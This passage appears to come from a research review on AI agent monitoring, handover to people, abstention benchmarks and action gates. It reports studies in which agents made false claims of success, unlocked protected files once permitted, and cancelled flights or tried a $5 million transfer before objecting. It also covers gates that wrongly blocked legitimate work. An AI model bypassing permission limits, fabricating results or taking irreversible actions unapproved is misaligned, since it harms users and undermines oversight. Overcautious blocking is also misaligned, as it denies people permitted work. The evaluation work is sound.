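The monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Kaynar and colleagues describe as stronger than any of the agents it supervised. A company that uses the strongest available model as its agent can't copy that arrangement. The checks in code would work just as well, because looking up a value or adding a column doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. The step-by-step supervision and the check for a changed question might work less well. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test a monitor that was only as strong as the agent.

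Some evidence suggests that a checker doesn't have to be stronger than the agent it checks. In RUIBench's robot tests, GPT-6 Astra was given the final images in a new conversation and identified most of the false claims by an agent running on the same model. In coding experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a critic that ran its own tests improved the average results of seven models, six of which cost more to use than the critic.

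Both checkers had a narrow question, a fresh start and direct access to evidence. An equally strong model that reads only the agent's transcript has only one or two of these advantages, and it may also miss the same errors as the agent. If the agent accepts half a table as complete, another copy of the same model may accept it too. For the strongest agents, giving the checker evidence that the agent didn't supply, such as the database's own row count, is therefore more promising than looking for a better judge of the same transcript.

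## When should an agent stop and hand the task to a person?

An agent should hand over the task when another attempt would probably be worse than taking up a person's time, counting any harm a wrong action could do. In practice, it can hand over when it has used up its retries, its verifier keeps returning "unknown", it lacks a permission, or nobody could undo the action. Agents often fail to stop when they should. In a test of 17 models, they correctly held back in only 59% of the tasks where they should have stopped, compared with 81% correct action in the tasks where they should have acted.

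### Four triggers

Reaching a retry limit is the easiest trigger to build, because the harness only has to count retries. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that records a failure whenever part of a task takes too many steps, and asks a person once the failures exceed a set limit. A low limit takes up more of the person's time, while a very high one leaves the agent to work without help. If the harness has separate retry limits for different remedies, it should try the promising remedies before handing the task to a person.

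A single "unknown" from a verifier may only mean that a log is slow. If the verifier still returns "unknown" at the deadline, the agent probably can't find out what happened, but a person may have access to other records.

A missing permission calls for a handover if nobody has authorised the agent to obtain it.

The fourth trigger applies before anything has failed, when the harness holds back a payment or a deletion until a person approves it. This works only if such requests are rare. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites warnings from long-standing research that frequent confirmation prompts cause alarm fatigue and lead people to trust the machine too readily. A welcome message can't be unsent either, but a mistake in one does too little harm to justify asking for approval each time.

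The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents who work together, requires an agent that stops to give a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. The software then opens a request to the right person. Many requests with the same reason may indicate a missing tool or an unclear policy.

### When a denial is a limit

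A denied permission can be a fault, such as a file someone locked by mistake, or a limit someone set on purpose to keep the agent out.

In RetryRealistic, the test with deliberately broken tools, Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this block on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's share rose only from 0% to 4.2%, so an agent needs the ability to make the repair as well as permission.

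Unlocking the files was harmless in the test because the researchers had locked them and wanted the agent to finish. In a company, a locked file might hold salaries. The operating system returns the same error in either case, and the agent may be able to unlock the file. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would record a breach of the company's rules as a recovery. More capable agents are also likely to be better at getting past such limits.

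The agent can't tell from a permission error whether it is allowed to fix the problem, so the developer has to decide beforehand. For example, the harness could let the agent change permissions on files it created and pass every other permission error to the file's owner.

### What to hand over

Suppose the call to send the welcome message has timed out, the messaging service doesn't accept idempotency keys, and the log of sent mail is down. A useful handover would look like this:

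| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Activate the customer's record and send exactly one welcome message. |
| Attempted | Activated the record. Requested the message once and got a timeout after ten seconds. Tried to read the log three times in ten minutes. |
| Known | The record is active. The log was unavailable each time. |
| Uncertain | Whether the message went out, got lost or is still in a queue. |
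| Decision needed | Can you look up the message in the provider's records? If not, should I send it again and risk a duplicate, or leave it and risk that the customer gets none? |

The handoff message contains much of the same information as the evidence contract, but it ends with a decision the person can make. Ending with "Please advise" would leave the person to work out the options.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the handover message include the original goal word for word, the reason for the handover and the agent's suggestion, clearly labelled as a suggestion. It also recommends saving the state of the run so that the agent can continue from the same point after the person answers. Without that state, a restarted agent might repeat steps it had already finished.

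For some decisions, the agent only needs to ask a person a short question. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a customer has two orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent asks a colleague, offers a list of answers, and uses a default if nobody responds in time. For an action that nobody can undo, the default should be to do nothing.

Commercial products already pass context to the person who takes over. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. None of these examples includes a test of whether that person understands the case. A summary can also repeat an agent's false claim, so it should come with the original tool results.

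### Comparing the costs

Let $H$ be the cost of the person's time and $c$ the cost of another attempt. Let $s$ be the chance that the attempt finishes the task correctly, $h$ the chance that it does harm, and $D$ the cost of that harm. Handing over now costs $H$. If the agent tries once more and a person takes over whenever that doesn't work, the expected cost is

$$c + (1-s)H + hD$$

This is less than $H$, so the agent should try again, when

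$$sH > c + hD$$

The left side is the expected saving of the person's time, and the right side is the cost of the attempt plus the expected harm. In the invented example below, the person's time costs \$5 and an attempt costs 10 cents.

| Situation | $s$ | $h$ | $D$ | Expected saving | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome message, first retry | 40% | 30% | \$1 | \$2.00 | \$0.40 | Try again |
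| Welcome message, after three failed retries | 6% | 30% | \$1 | \$0.30 | \$0.40 | Hand over |
| Card payment, first retry | 40% | 30% | \$60 | \$2.00 | \$18.10 | Hand over |
| Card payment, retry with idempotency key | 40% | 0% | \$60 | \$2.00 | \$0.10 | Try again |

On a first retry with a 30% risk of a duplicate, the agent should try again only if a duplicate costs less than about \$6.33. The key changes the decision for the payment because it removes the risk of a duplicate, though a double payment would be just as harmful. These numbers are hard to estimate in practice, but rough estimates are often enough. In the payment example without a key, handing over would still be cheaper even if the harm were five times smaller.

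The formula assumes that a person is available and decides correctly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) also accounts for the time spent waiting for an answer. In its model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it or ask a busy person. As with retries, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed.

In the worked example, a search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, and each period of delay costs 1. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The person is available half the time. The agent should ask immediately if the interruption costs up to 1.5, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after only six even if it costs 60.

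An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. In the model, an agent with other work left may do better to ask sooner, since the person can answer in the meantime. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. With the welcome message, the agent could ask a person, continue with the customer's other paperwork and keep trying the log. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask.

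When several agents share one person, which question that person should answer next depends on all the questions waiting. In simulated cases, a rule that considers all of them reduced costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. But the model behind this rule assumes that searches never do harm, so its thresholds don't apply directly to a retry that might charge a card twice.

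### Do agents hold back when they should?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one pair, for example, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The information is consistent in the first task, but in the second a registry lists 2025 as the approved version, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

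An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets one task in every pair wrong. The main score counts only pairs where the agent got both tasks right, so either kind of agent scores zero.

| Model | Acted correctly | Held back correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
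| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same combined score, but Gemini acts too readily and Claude misses more of the tasks it should do. The test doesn't show how much of Claude's shortfall is due to excessive caution, because an agent also loses the point if it tries the required action and fails.

Tool failures were among the easier reasons to stop. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped in every tool-failure task whose ordinary version they had completed. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, and models got both versions right in only 28% of task pairs on average. This resembles RetryRealistic's finding that agents handle an explicit refusal better than a plausible but incomplete table.

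In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took no harmful action but also didn't refuse or ask, so a person wouldn't know that a decision was needed. In another 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting.

In 2.6% of runs, agents objected only while or after acting. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Handing the task to a person at that point is too late, because the customer has already lost the seat. In another task, three models tried to transfer \$5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance prevented the payment.

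In tasks where the reason to stop came up partway through, 74% of the agents' failures happened after a tool had already returned that reason. Agents were about as likely to refuse when the task would change something (63%) as when it only involved getting information (62%). A harness therefore shouldn't rely on the model to recognize irreversible actions. It can list the tools that take such actions in advance and block each call to them until a person approves it.

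### Recognising an impossible task

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they lack a tool they need. They had three strong models solve tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that all three had used. This produced 1,036 tasks. Reviewers checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools.

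Nine models had instructions to assess each task first and reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing. GPT-5.5 was the best at stopping but still continued in 23.5% of the impossible tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B continued in 73.9%. Yet Qwen3.5-9B succeeded more often on the original tasks, at 57.9% compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5. These success rates don't show how often a model refused a task it could have done, because ordinary mistakes lower them too.

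Agents that stopped late used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as agents that stopped early. GPT-5.5 averaged about 6,000 tokens when it stopped late and 1,300 when it stopped early. The difference is small for one task but adds up over thousands of tasks.

The paper treats these continued runs as failures, but elsewhere it gives exactly the same counts for impossible tasks that each model completed correctly. It is therefore unclear how many of the runs produced a wrong answer. In 91 of 100 such cases the researchers examined, the model had answered without calling any of the required tools, perhaps because it had memorised the benchmark. Even when correct, such an answer is unsupported, and the instructions forbade replacing a missing tool with the model's own knowledge.

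Agents continued with impossible tasks much less often when one model planned the task and another carried it out. Qwen3.5-122B continued in 57.8% of impossible tasks on its own, but in only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes missing tools before work begins. But they tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that refused every task would have scored a perfect 0%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the pairs can tell impossible tasks from possible ones.

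### Stopping runs that look likely to fail

A person who steps in at an agent's first mistake will interrupt many runs in which the agent could have corrected itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and office software. The agents corrected 725 of these errors without help, with the share ranging from 33% to 66% across four sets of runs. In one run, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake a step later and went back to the airline's site. Waiting a few steps therefore often seems worthwhile, although an agent that corrects an error may still fail the task, and the study covered mostly older models.

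A harness could instead try to predict which runs will fail. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on completed coding runs with known outcomes. After the fifth tool step and every third step from then on, the monitor reads the agent's last three actions and their results, and ends the run if its failure score passes a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold to cut off no more than 5% of successful runs in separate calibration data, then replayed complete runs to see which ones the monitor would have stopped.

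| Coding tasks and agent | Successful runs cut off | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 (1.0%) | 6 of 119 (5.0%) | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 (0%) | 0 of 99 (0%) | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 (27.8%) | 30 of 69 (43.5%) | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 (8.4%) | 21 of 106 (19.8%) | −30.6% |

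With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, the monitor ended more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed. The cost per solved task still fell by about a quarter, but the agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144. The 5% limit didn't hold on these tasks, possibly because successful runs were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to stop each one.

Early stopping lowers the cost per solved task if

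$$g > m + r$$

where $g$ is the share of running costs saved, $m$ is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and $r$ is the share of successful runs lost. A large model can predict failures better and still cost too much. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, but on the Claude runs from SWE-bench Verified it saved 16.0% of running costs and spent 44.9% on monitoring.

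This rule treats all tasks as interchangeable. It suits a company that has more tasks than it can run, but not a customer who needs one particular fault fixed. For that customer, a high failure score should lead to a closer check or a handover, so that a false alarm takes some of a person's time but doesn't end a run that would have succeeded.

### What happens when real people take over

Few studies have measured what happens after an agent hands a task to real staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. In the experiment, 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled some standard enquiries, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Software monitored the agent's chats and passed some to the supervising worker, who could also step in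 unprompted.

The table compares the agent's chats with similar ones that a person handled from the start. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within a week. Customers gave ratings from one to five.

| Reason for the handover | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
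| Customer frustrated or doubtful | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

When the agent reached the limit of its abilities, workers could generally take over the chat without a measurable loss of quality, but the customer spent more time than if a person had handled it from the start. The cost of another attempt, $c$ in the formula above, should therefore include the customer's time as well as the computing cost.

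Handovers worked much worse once the customer was frustrated. These handovers tended to come late in the chat, and the workers then wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. The researchers conclude that people should step in earlier, but the evidence for this is weaker than a fully randomised experiment would provide. Alibaba randomly assigned the workers but not the reason for a handover or its timing, so frustrated customers may have had harder problems to begin with.

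The agent handed over 65% of its chats, and a current agent would probably need less help. The experiment also didn't compare types of handover report, so it doesn't show how much a clear account of what the agent tried would have helped the workers.

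## Do these measures make agents give up on tasks they could finish?

Some measures do, but others help agents finish more tasks. In RetryRealistic, every task had a way around the fault. A monitor that sent corrections raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and lowered honest failures from 37.1% to 33.0%. An instruction to be honest left correct answers almost unchanged and raised honest failures to about 41.4%. The clearest examples of lost work come from a gate that rejected valid requests.

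### Counting both errors

A lower rate of false claims doesn't show what happened to the runs that no longer end in one. Let $C$, $F$ and $H$ be the shares of runs that end in a completed task, a false claim and an honest failure. They add up to 1, so any changes in them must cancel out:

$$\Delta C + \Delta H = -\Delta F$$

Suppose a measure cuts false claims from 20 to 10 in every 100 runs. The agent may now complete 10 more tasks, abandon 10 more, or complete 5 fewer and abandon 15 more. The rate of false claims is the same in all three cases.

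The count also has to separate recoverable tasks, which the agent could still finish by permitted means, from unrecoverable ones.

| Ending | Recoverable task | Unrecoverable task |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Best result | Impossible |
| False claim | Error | Error |
| Honest failure | Premature give-up | Best result |

On an unrecoverable task, every false claim that a measure prevents becomes an honest failure, so caution costs nothing. If a share $\rho$ of the tasks is recoverable, the overall rate of honest failure is

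$$H = \rho H_r + (1-\rho)H_u$$

where $H_r$ is the rate on recoverable tasks and $H_u$ the rate on the others. Only $H_r$ measures premature give-ups, and a study that publishes only $H$ can't reveal it.

A rise in $H_r$ isn't always a loss. If an honest failure replaces a false claim of success, the task was unfinished before too, and the user now knows it. The rise is a loss when an honest failure replaces a completed task, so the best guide to a measure's harm is the share of recoverable tasks that agents complete. A measure that rescues ten tasks and spoils ten others leaves that share unchanged. Running each task with and without the measure shows how many it rescues and how many it spoils.

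Whether a task is recoverable also depends on the agent's skill. *UndoBench* (2026) therefore first tests whether an agent completes a task without a fault. Agents did so in 83.5% of 2,880 trials. When the researchers added a fault, agents completed 46.7% of the trials that had succeeded without one. Counting the trials that failed even without a fault as abandoned would wrongly attribute a lack of skill to the fault.

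*Bench2Robust* (2026) trained agents on simulated tool failures but didn't reward them for stopping correctly, so its results can't show whether agents learn when to stop.

### Completed and abandoned tasks in RetryRealistic

In RetryRealistic there was always a way around the fault, so an honest failure at least looks like giving up too early. The table shows how the measures Kaynar and colleagues tested changed the outcomes of 2,100 runs. The share of honest failures for the honesty prompt is calculated from the other two shares.

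| Measure | Correct | Honest failure | Change in correct | Change in honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 37.1% | | |
| Honesty prompt | 44.9% | 41.4% | −0.7 points | +4.3 points |
| Monitor with code checks only | 54.7% | 31.9% | +9.1 points | −5.2 points |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 33.0% | +10.7 points | −4.1 points |

All three measures reduced fabrication. With the honesty prompt, agents produced about 76 fewer fabrications, 15 fewer correct answers and 90 more honest failures. The prompt mostly made agents admit failure on tasks they weren't finishing anyway. The small loss of correct answers could be due to chance.

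The full monitor produced about 225 more correct answers but only about 137 fewer fabrications, so some of the gain must have come from runs that would otherwise have been honest failures. This fits the monitor's design, because the model that supervises each step also checks for agents that quit after one error without trying an alternative. The model that checks the final answer doesn't help with early quitting, because its instructions forbid vetoing an honest report that data was unavailable.

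Part of the gain may come from how agents report their results. If an agent said only that its results were in a file, the grader counted that as an honest failure. The monitor prompts the agent to restate the results, so an agent that had already found the right answer could move from "honest failure" to "correct" without doing any more of the task.

Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks under the monitor, although the average across the four agents rose. Its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and its rate of fabrications fell by 6.9 points, so its honest failures must have risen by 12.6 points, from 18.1% to 30.7% of runs. In 525 runs, that is about 30 fewer correct answers and 66 more honest failures. The other three agents gave more correct answers under the monitor, and the two Llama models improved most, by roughly 20 points each.

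Haiku had less room to improve than the Llama models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4 started even higher and still gained six points. Haiku may have been more likely to abandon a correct answer when the monitor wrongly vetoed it, though the published results include no test of this.

The rate of honest failure overstates how often agents gave up. It includes runs with no answer, and an agent that used all 20 steps without answering kept going too long. It also includes runs with denied permissions, which agents almost never finished. If they had no realistic way to finish, they were right to stop.

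### Giving agents a way to ask for help

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored agents separately on recoverable and unrecoverable faults. They broke the working environment for 102 software repair tasks in 12 ways. In some runs, the agent couldn't edit the source code because only an administrator could unlock it. In others, the environment failed twice and then worked again. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool for handing the task over to a person. Without the tool, agents could still end a run and mark the work as unverified.

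When agents needed outside help, they usually had enough evidence to know it after seven or eight steps. Without the handover tool, they then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs reached the harness's limit. With the tool, they made an average of 17.5 more calls, and 6.7% of the runs reached the limit. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the error became unrecoverable. In both studies, many agents continued too long.

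The tool sometimes caused agents to give up on faults that would have cleared. In ten runs, the agent handed over without repairing anything, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. All ten runs failed, and they make up about 1% of the roughly 816 runs with this fault. Nine of them used GPT-5.6 Terra.

Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, which is 13 fewer repairs in 204 runs, so the nine handovers explain only part of the drop. The average success rate on these faults across all eight models fell by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues mark none of the eight changes as statistically significant. For most models, then, the tool prevented a lot of useless work with little loss of success on temporary faults.

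An agent that stops can also resume the task once the fault is repaired. In a second experiment, a harness reminded Qwen3-Coder-30B to review its options when the errors showed that it was stuck. If the agent asked for help, a script repaired the environment and the agent continued. With the reminders, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without a fault stayed at about 50%. A company would need a person to make these repairs, so its gain would depend on how quickly that person responds.

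### Adding gates one at a time

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a series of gates on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in the airline and shop tasks of tau2-bench. Before an agent changed a booking or an order, a second model read a shortened version of the conversation and the company's policy, and decided whether to approve the change. Each condition added a stronger response when the second model objected.

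| Condition | What the harness does if the checking model objects |
|---|---|
| C0: no gates | There is no check |
| C1: verification | Records the objection and makes the change anyway |
| C2: verification and correction | Lets the agent redraft up to twice, then makes the change |
| C3: all of these and safe termination | Blocks the change if the redrafts also fail, ends the run and hands over to a person |

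By design, C1 can't prevent a forbidden change, and C2 can prevent one only if the agent changes its plan. Neither can end a run. Im's significance tests compare only C0 with C3, so they don't measure how much each step contributed.

Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%). Im paired each of these runs with one under C3 and counted the pairs that differed. The totals below add up Im's figures for both models and both businesses. A decision is right if the agent made a change when the task called for one, or made none when it didn't.

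| Outcome | Only without gates | Only with all gates | Net effect of the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden change | 21 | 15 | 6 fewer |
| Right decision about making a change | 78 | 48 | 30 fewer |

With the gates, agents made six fewer forbidden changes but also 30 fewer right decisions, so the number of runs that lacked a required change must have risen by 36. At face value, the gates prevented six wrong changes and 36 necessary ones.

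None of Im's eight tests of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chance could also produce many differences of this kind, since two setups without active gates had different results on 14 of 50 airline tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the gates did harm, but it gives no good evidence that they helped. It also doesn't test whether a change had the right content.

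The harness used safe termination in 15 runs, too few to account for all 36. Im traced two runs in which a gate stopped legitimate work. In one, the customer wanted to modify a pending order. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status came at character 950. Without proof that the order was pending, the model repeatedly rejected the change, and the harness ended the run.

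In the other, the shortened conversation left out the messages in which the customer proved their identity. After three rejections, the agent stopped trying to cancel and return the orders. The harness recorded no block, so a count of blocked runs would not include this run. The shop's tools returned results longer than 800 characters 59.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the airline's, which may help explain why the gates tended to do worse in the shop.

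These cases also show that the effect of a mistaken objection depends on the response to it. Under C3, the objection left the task unfinished. Under C1, it would only have added a line to the log, and under C2, the change would have gone ahead if the agent had kept insisting on it.

### Fixed rules that block forbidden actions

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports better results on the same airline tasks with four rules written in ordinary code. The rules read the airline's database before each change. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, and another blocks changes to the number of passengers. When a rule blocks a change, the agent receives the reason and can make a new plan.

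The rules raised GPT-4o mini's success from 29.6% to 42.0% of 250 runs. In a repeat with three times as many runs, success rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. A forbidden change usually makes the whole task fail, so blocking one can leave the agent a chance to finish correctly. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a rule blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

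In task 48, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the rules solved this task in all 16 runs across several models and settings, compared with at most once in 16 runs without them. The rule worked because it checked the booking itself instead of relying on the customer's story.

In task 39, repeated refusals stopped the agent from making a forbidden change but didn't help it find a permitted plan, so it failed all five runs. It had apparently never solved this task without the rules either, so the refusals didn't reduce the number of tasks it completed.

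A rule can also forbid a step that the task needs. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked change with the correct solution.

| Rule | Changes blocked | Blocked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed | 161 | 0 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage must match the allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Basic economy restrictions (not among the final four) | 18 | 3 |
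| Number of passengers is fixed | 9 | 0 |

The baggage rule was almost always wrong, and removing it from the full set of five raised the success rate by three points. But removing the passenger rule, which was never wrong, raised it by four, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but did worse on three tasks in which a rule had blocked something. In the shop, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes, extra rules lowered success slightly, from 40 to 37 of 64 runs. A programming error there had blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

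Reading the database probably explains much of the difference from Im's gates, because a rule that reads it directly can't miss an order status that lies beyond a character limit. But the comparison is loose, because the two studies used different agents and different measures. Reddy and colleagues judged success by the final state of the database, while Im counted only whether a change happened.

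### Returning a correction or ending the run

A harness that returns a correction gives the agent another chance, but agents often don't use it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models that checked their own actions before carrying them out, using an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. Only about 5–21% of the runs with a rejected action succeeded, and the researchers conclude that the agents struggled to recover.

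The agents didn't do much better without rejections, though. They succeeded in 18.7% of the runs whose only setbacks were rejections and in 21.3% of the runs without any rejection or tool error. The low success rate therefore seems to be due mostly to weak agents rather than the checks.

Sah and colleagues also replayed the runs to see what would have happened if the harness had ended each one after three rejections in a row. Only 28 of 1,980 runs had reached that point, and one of those had gone on to succeed. In each of the 28, the checking model had given the same reason every time. Stopping then therefore loses few successful runs, as long as the rejection is correct. If it is wrong, as with the pending order, further attempts may not help either, but a person who can see the whole order could approve the change.

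The content of a correction matters too. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested warnings that leave every decision to the agent. Ordinary code looks for suspicious tool results, such as a negative price, and passes them on unchanged with a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. In 320 pairs of runs with faulty results, these notes raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. The agent completed the task only with the notes in 62 pairs and only without them in seven.

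The list of alternative tools seems to account for the gain. In a separate comparison, agents given a warning without the list completed tasks at the same rate as agents given no warning, and restoring the list raised the rate by 11.4 points. With the full notes, agents stopped calling tools after only 3.9% of warnings. The evidence suggests that a correction should name both the problem and a next step, such as a log the agent can read.

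False alarms are still a risk. When Panthi and Abdelfattah ran tasks without faults, the notes rescued five runs and spoiled five. Even without such notes, agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reported problems that didn't exist in 26.8% of trials. When given a general instruction to check each tool result, agents still noticed open errors more often than wrong values that looked normal.

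Some agents ignore corrections or stop because of other difficulties. *Wink* (2026) examined cases in which coding agents stayed off course after a correction. The agent disregarded the correction in 37% of these cases and ended the task too early in 22%.

A harness can also end a run when the agent hasn't given up. In their study of progress reports, Wang and colleagues compared ending runs based on the agent's status tags with ending them when the agent stopped calling tools. Agents completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks with the tags. A missing tag ended 22.7% of those runs, and a premature claim of completion ended 1.6%. The agents with tags also had longer instructions, so the rule for ending runs may not explain the whole difference.

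### Which studies measured which error

Most studies measure either false claims or completed tasks. The table shows what each one can contribute to the answer.

| Study and measure | Counted false claims? | Counted completed tasks? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues, monitor | Yes | Yes | Fewer false claims and more completed tasks, except with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Kaynar and colleagues, honesty prompt | Yes | Yes | Fewer false claims, almost no change in completed tasks |
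| Liu, evidence-carrying termination | Yes | Yes | No unsupported stops, slightly more supported completions, many unfinished tasks |
| Zhu and colleagues, evidence contract | Yes | No, since the tool had already failed | Far fewer false claims |
| Chen and colleagues, handover tool | No | Yes | Much less useless work, ten premature handovers |
| Im, gates C0 to C3 | No, forbidden changes instead | Partly, since it ignored the content of changes | No significant effect |
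| Reddy and colleagues, fixed rules | No | Yes | More completed tasks, but one rule was usually wrong |
| Panthi and Abdelfattah, warnings | No | Yes | 62 tasks gained, seven lost |
| Mansoor and colleagues, checking without retrying | No | Yes | More completed tasks than with blind retries |

Only the first three rows cover both errors, and two of them come from the same test. A study can detect lost work by counting completed tasks alone, but not by counting only false claims, however large the improvement it reports.
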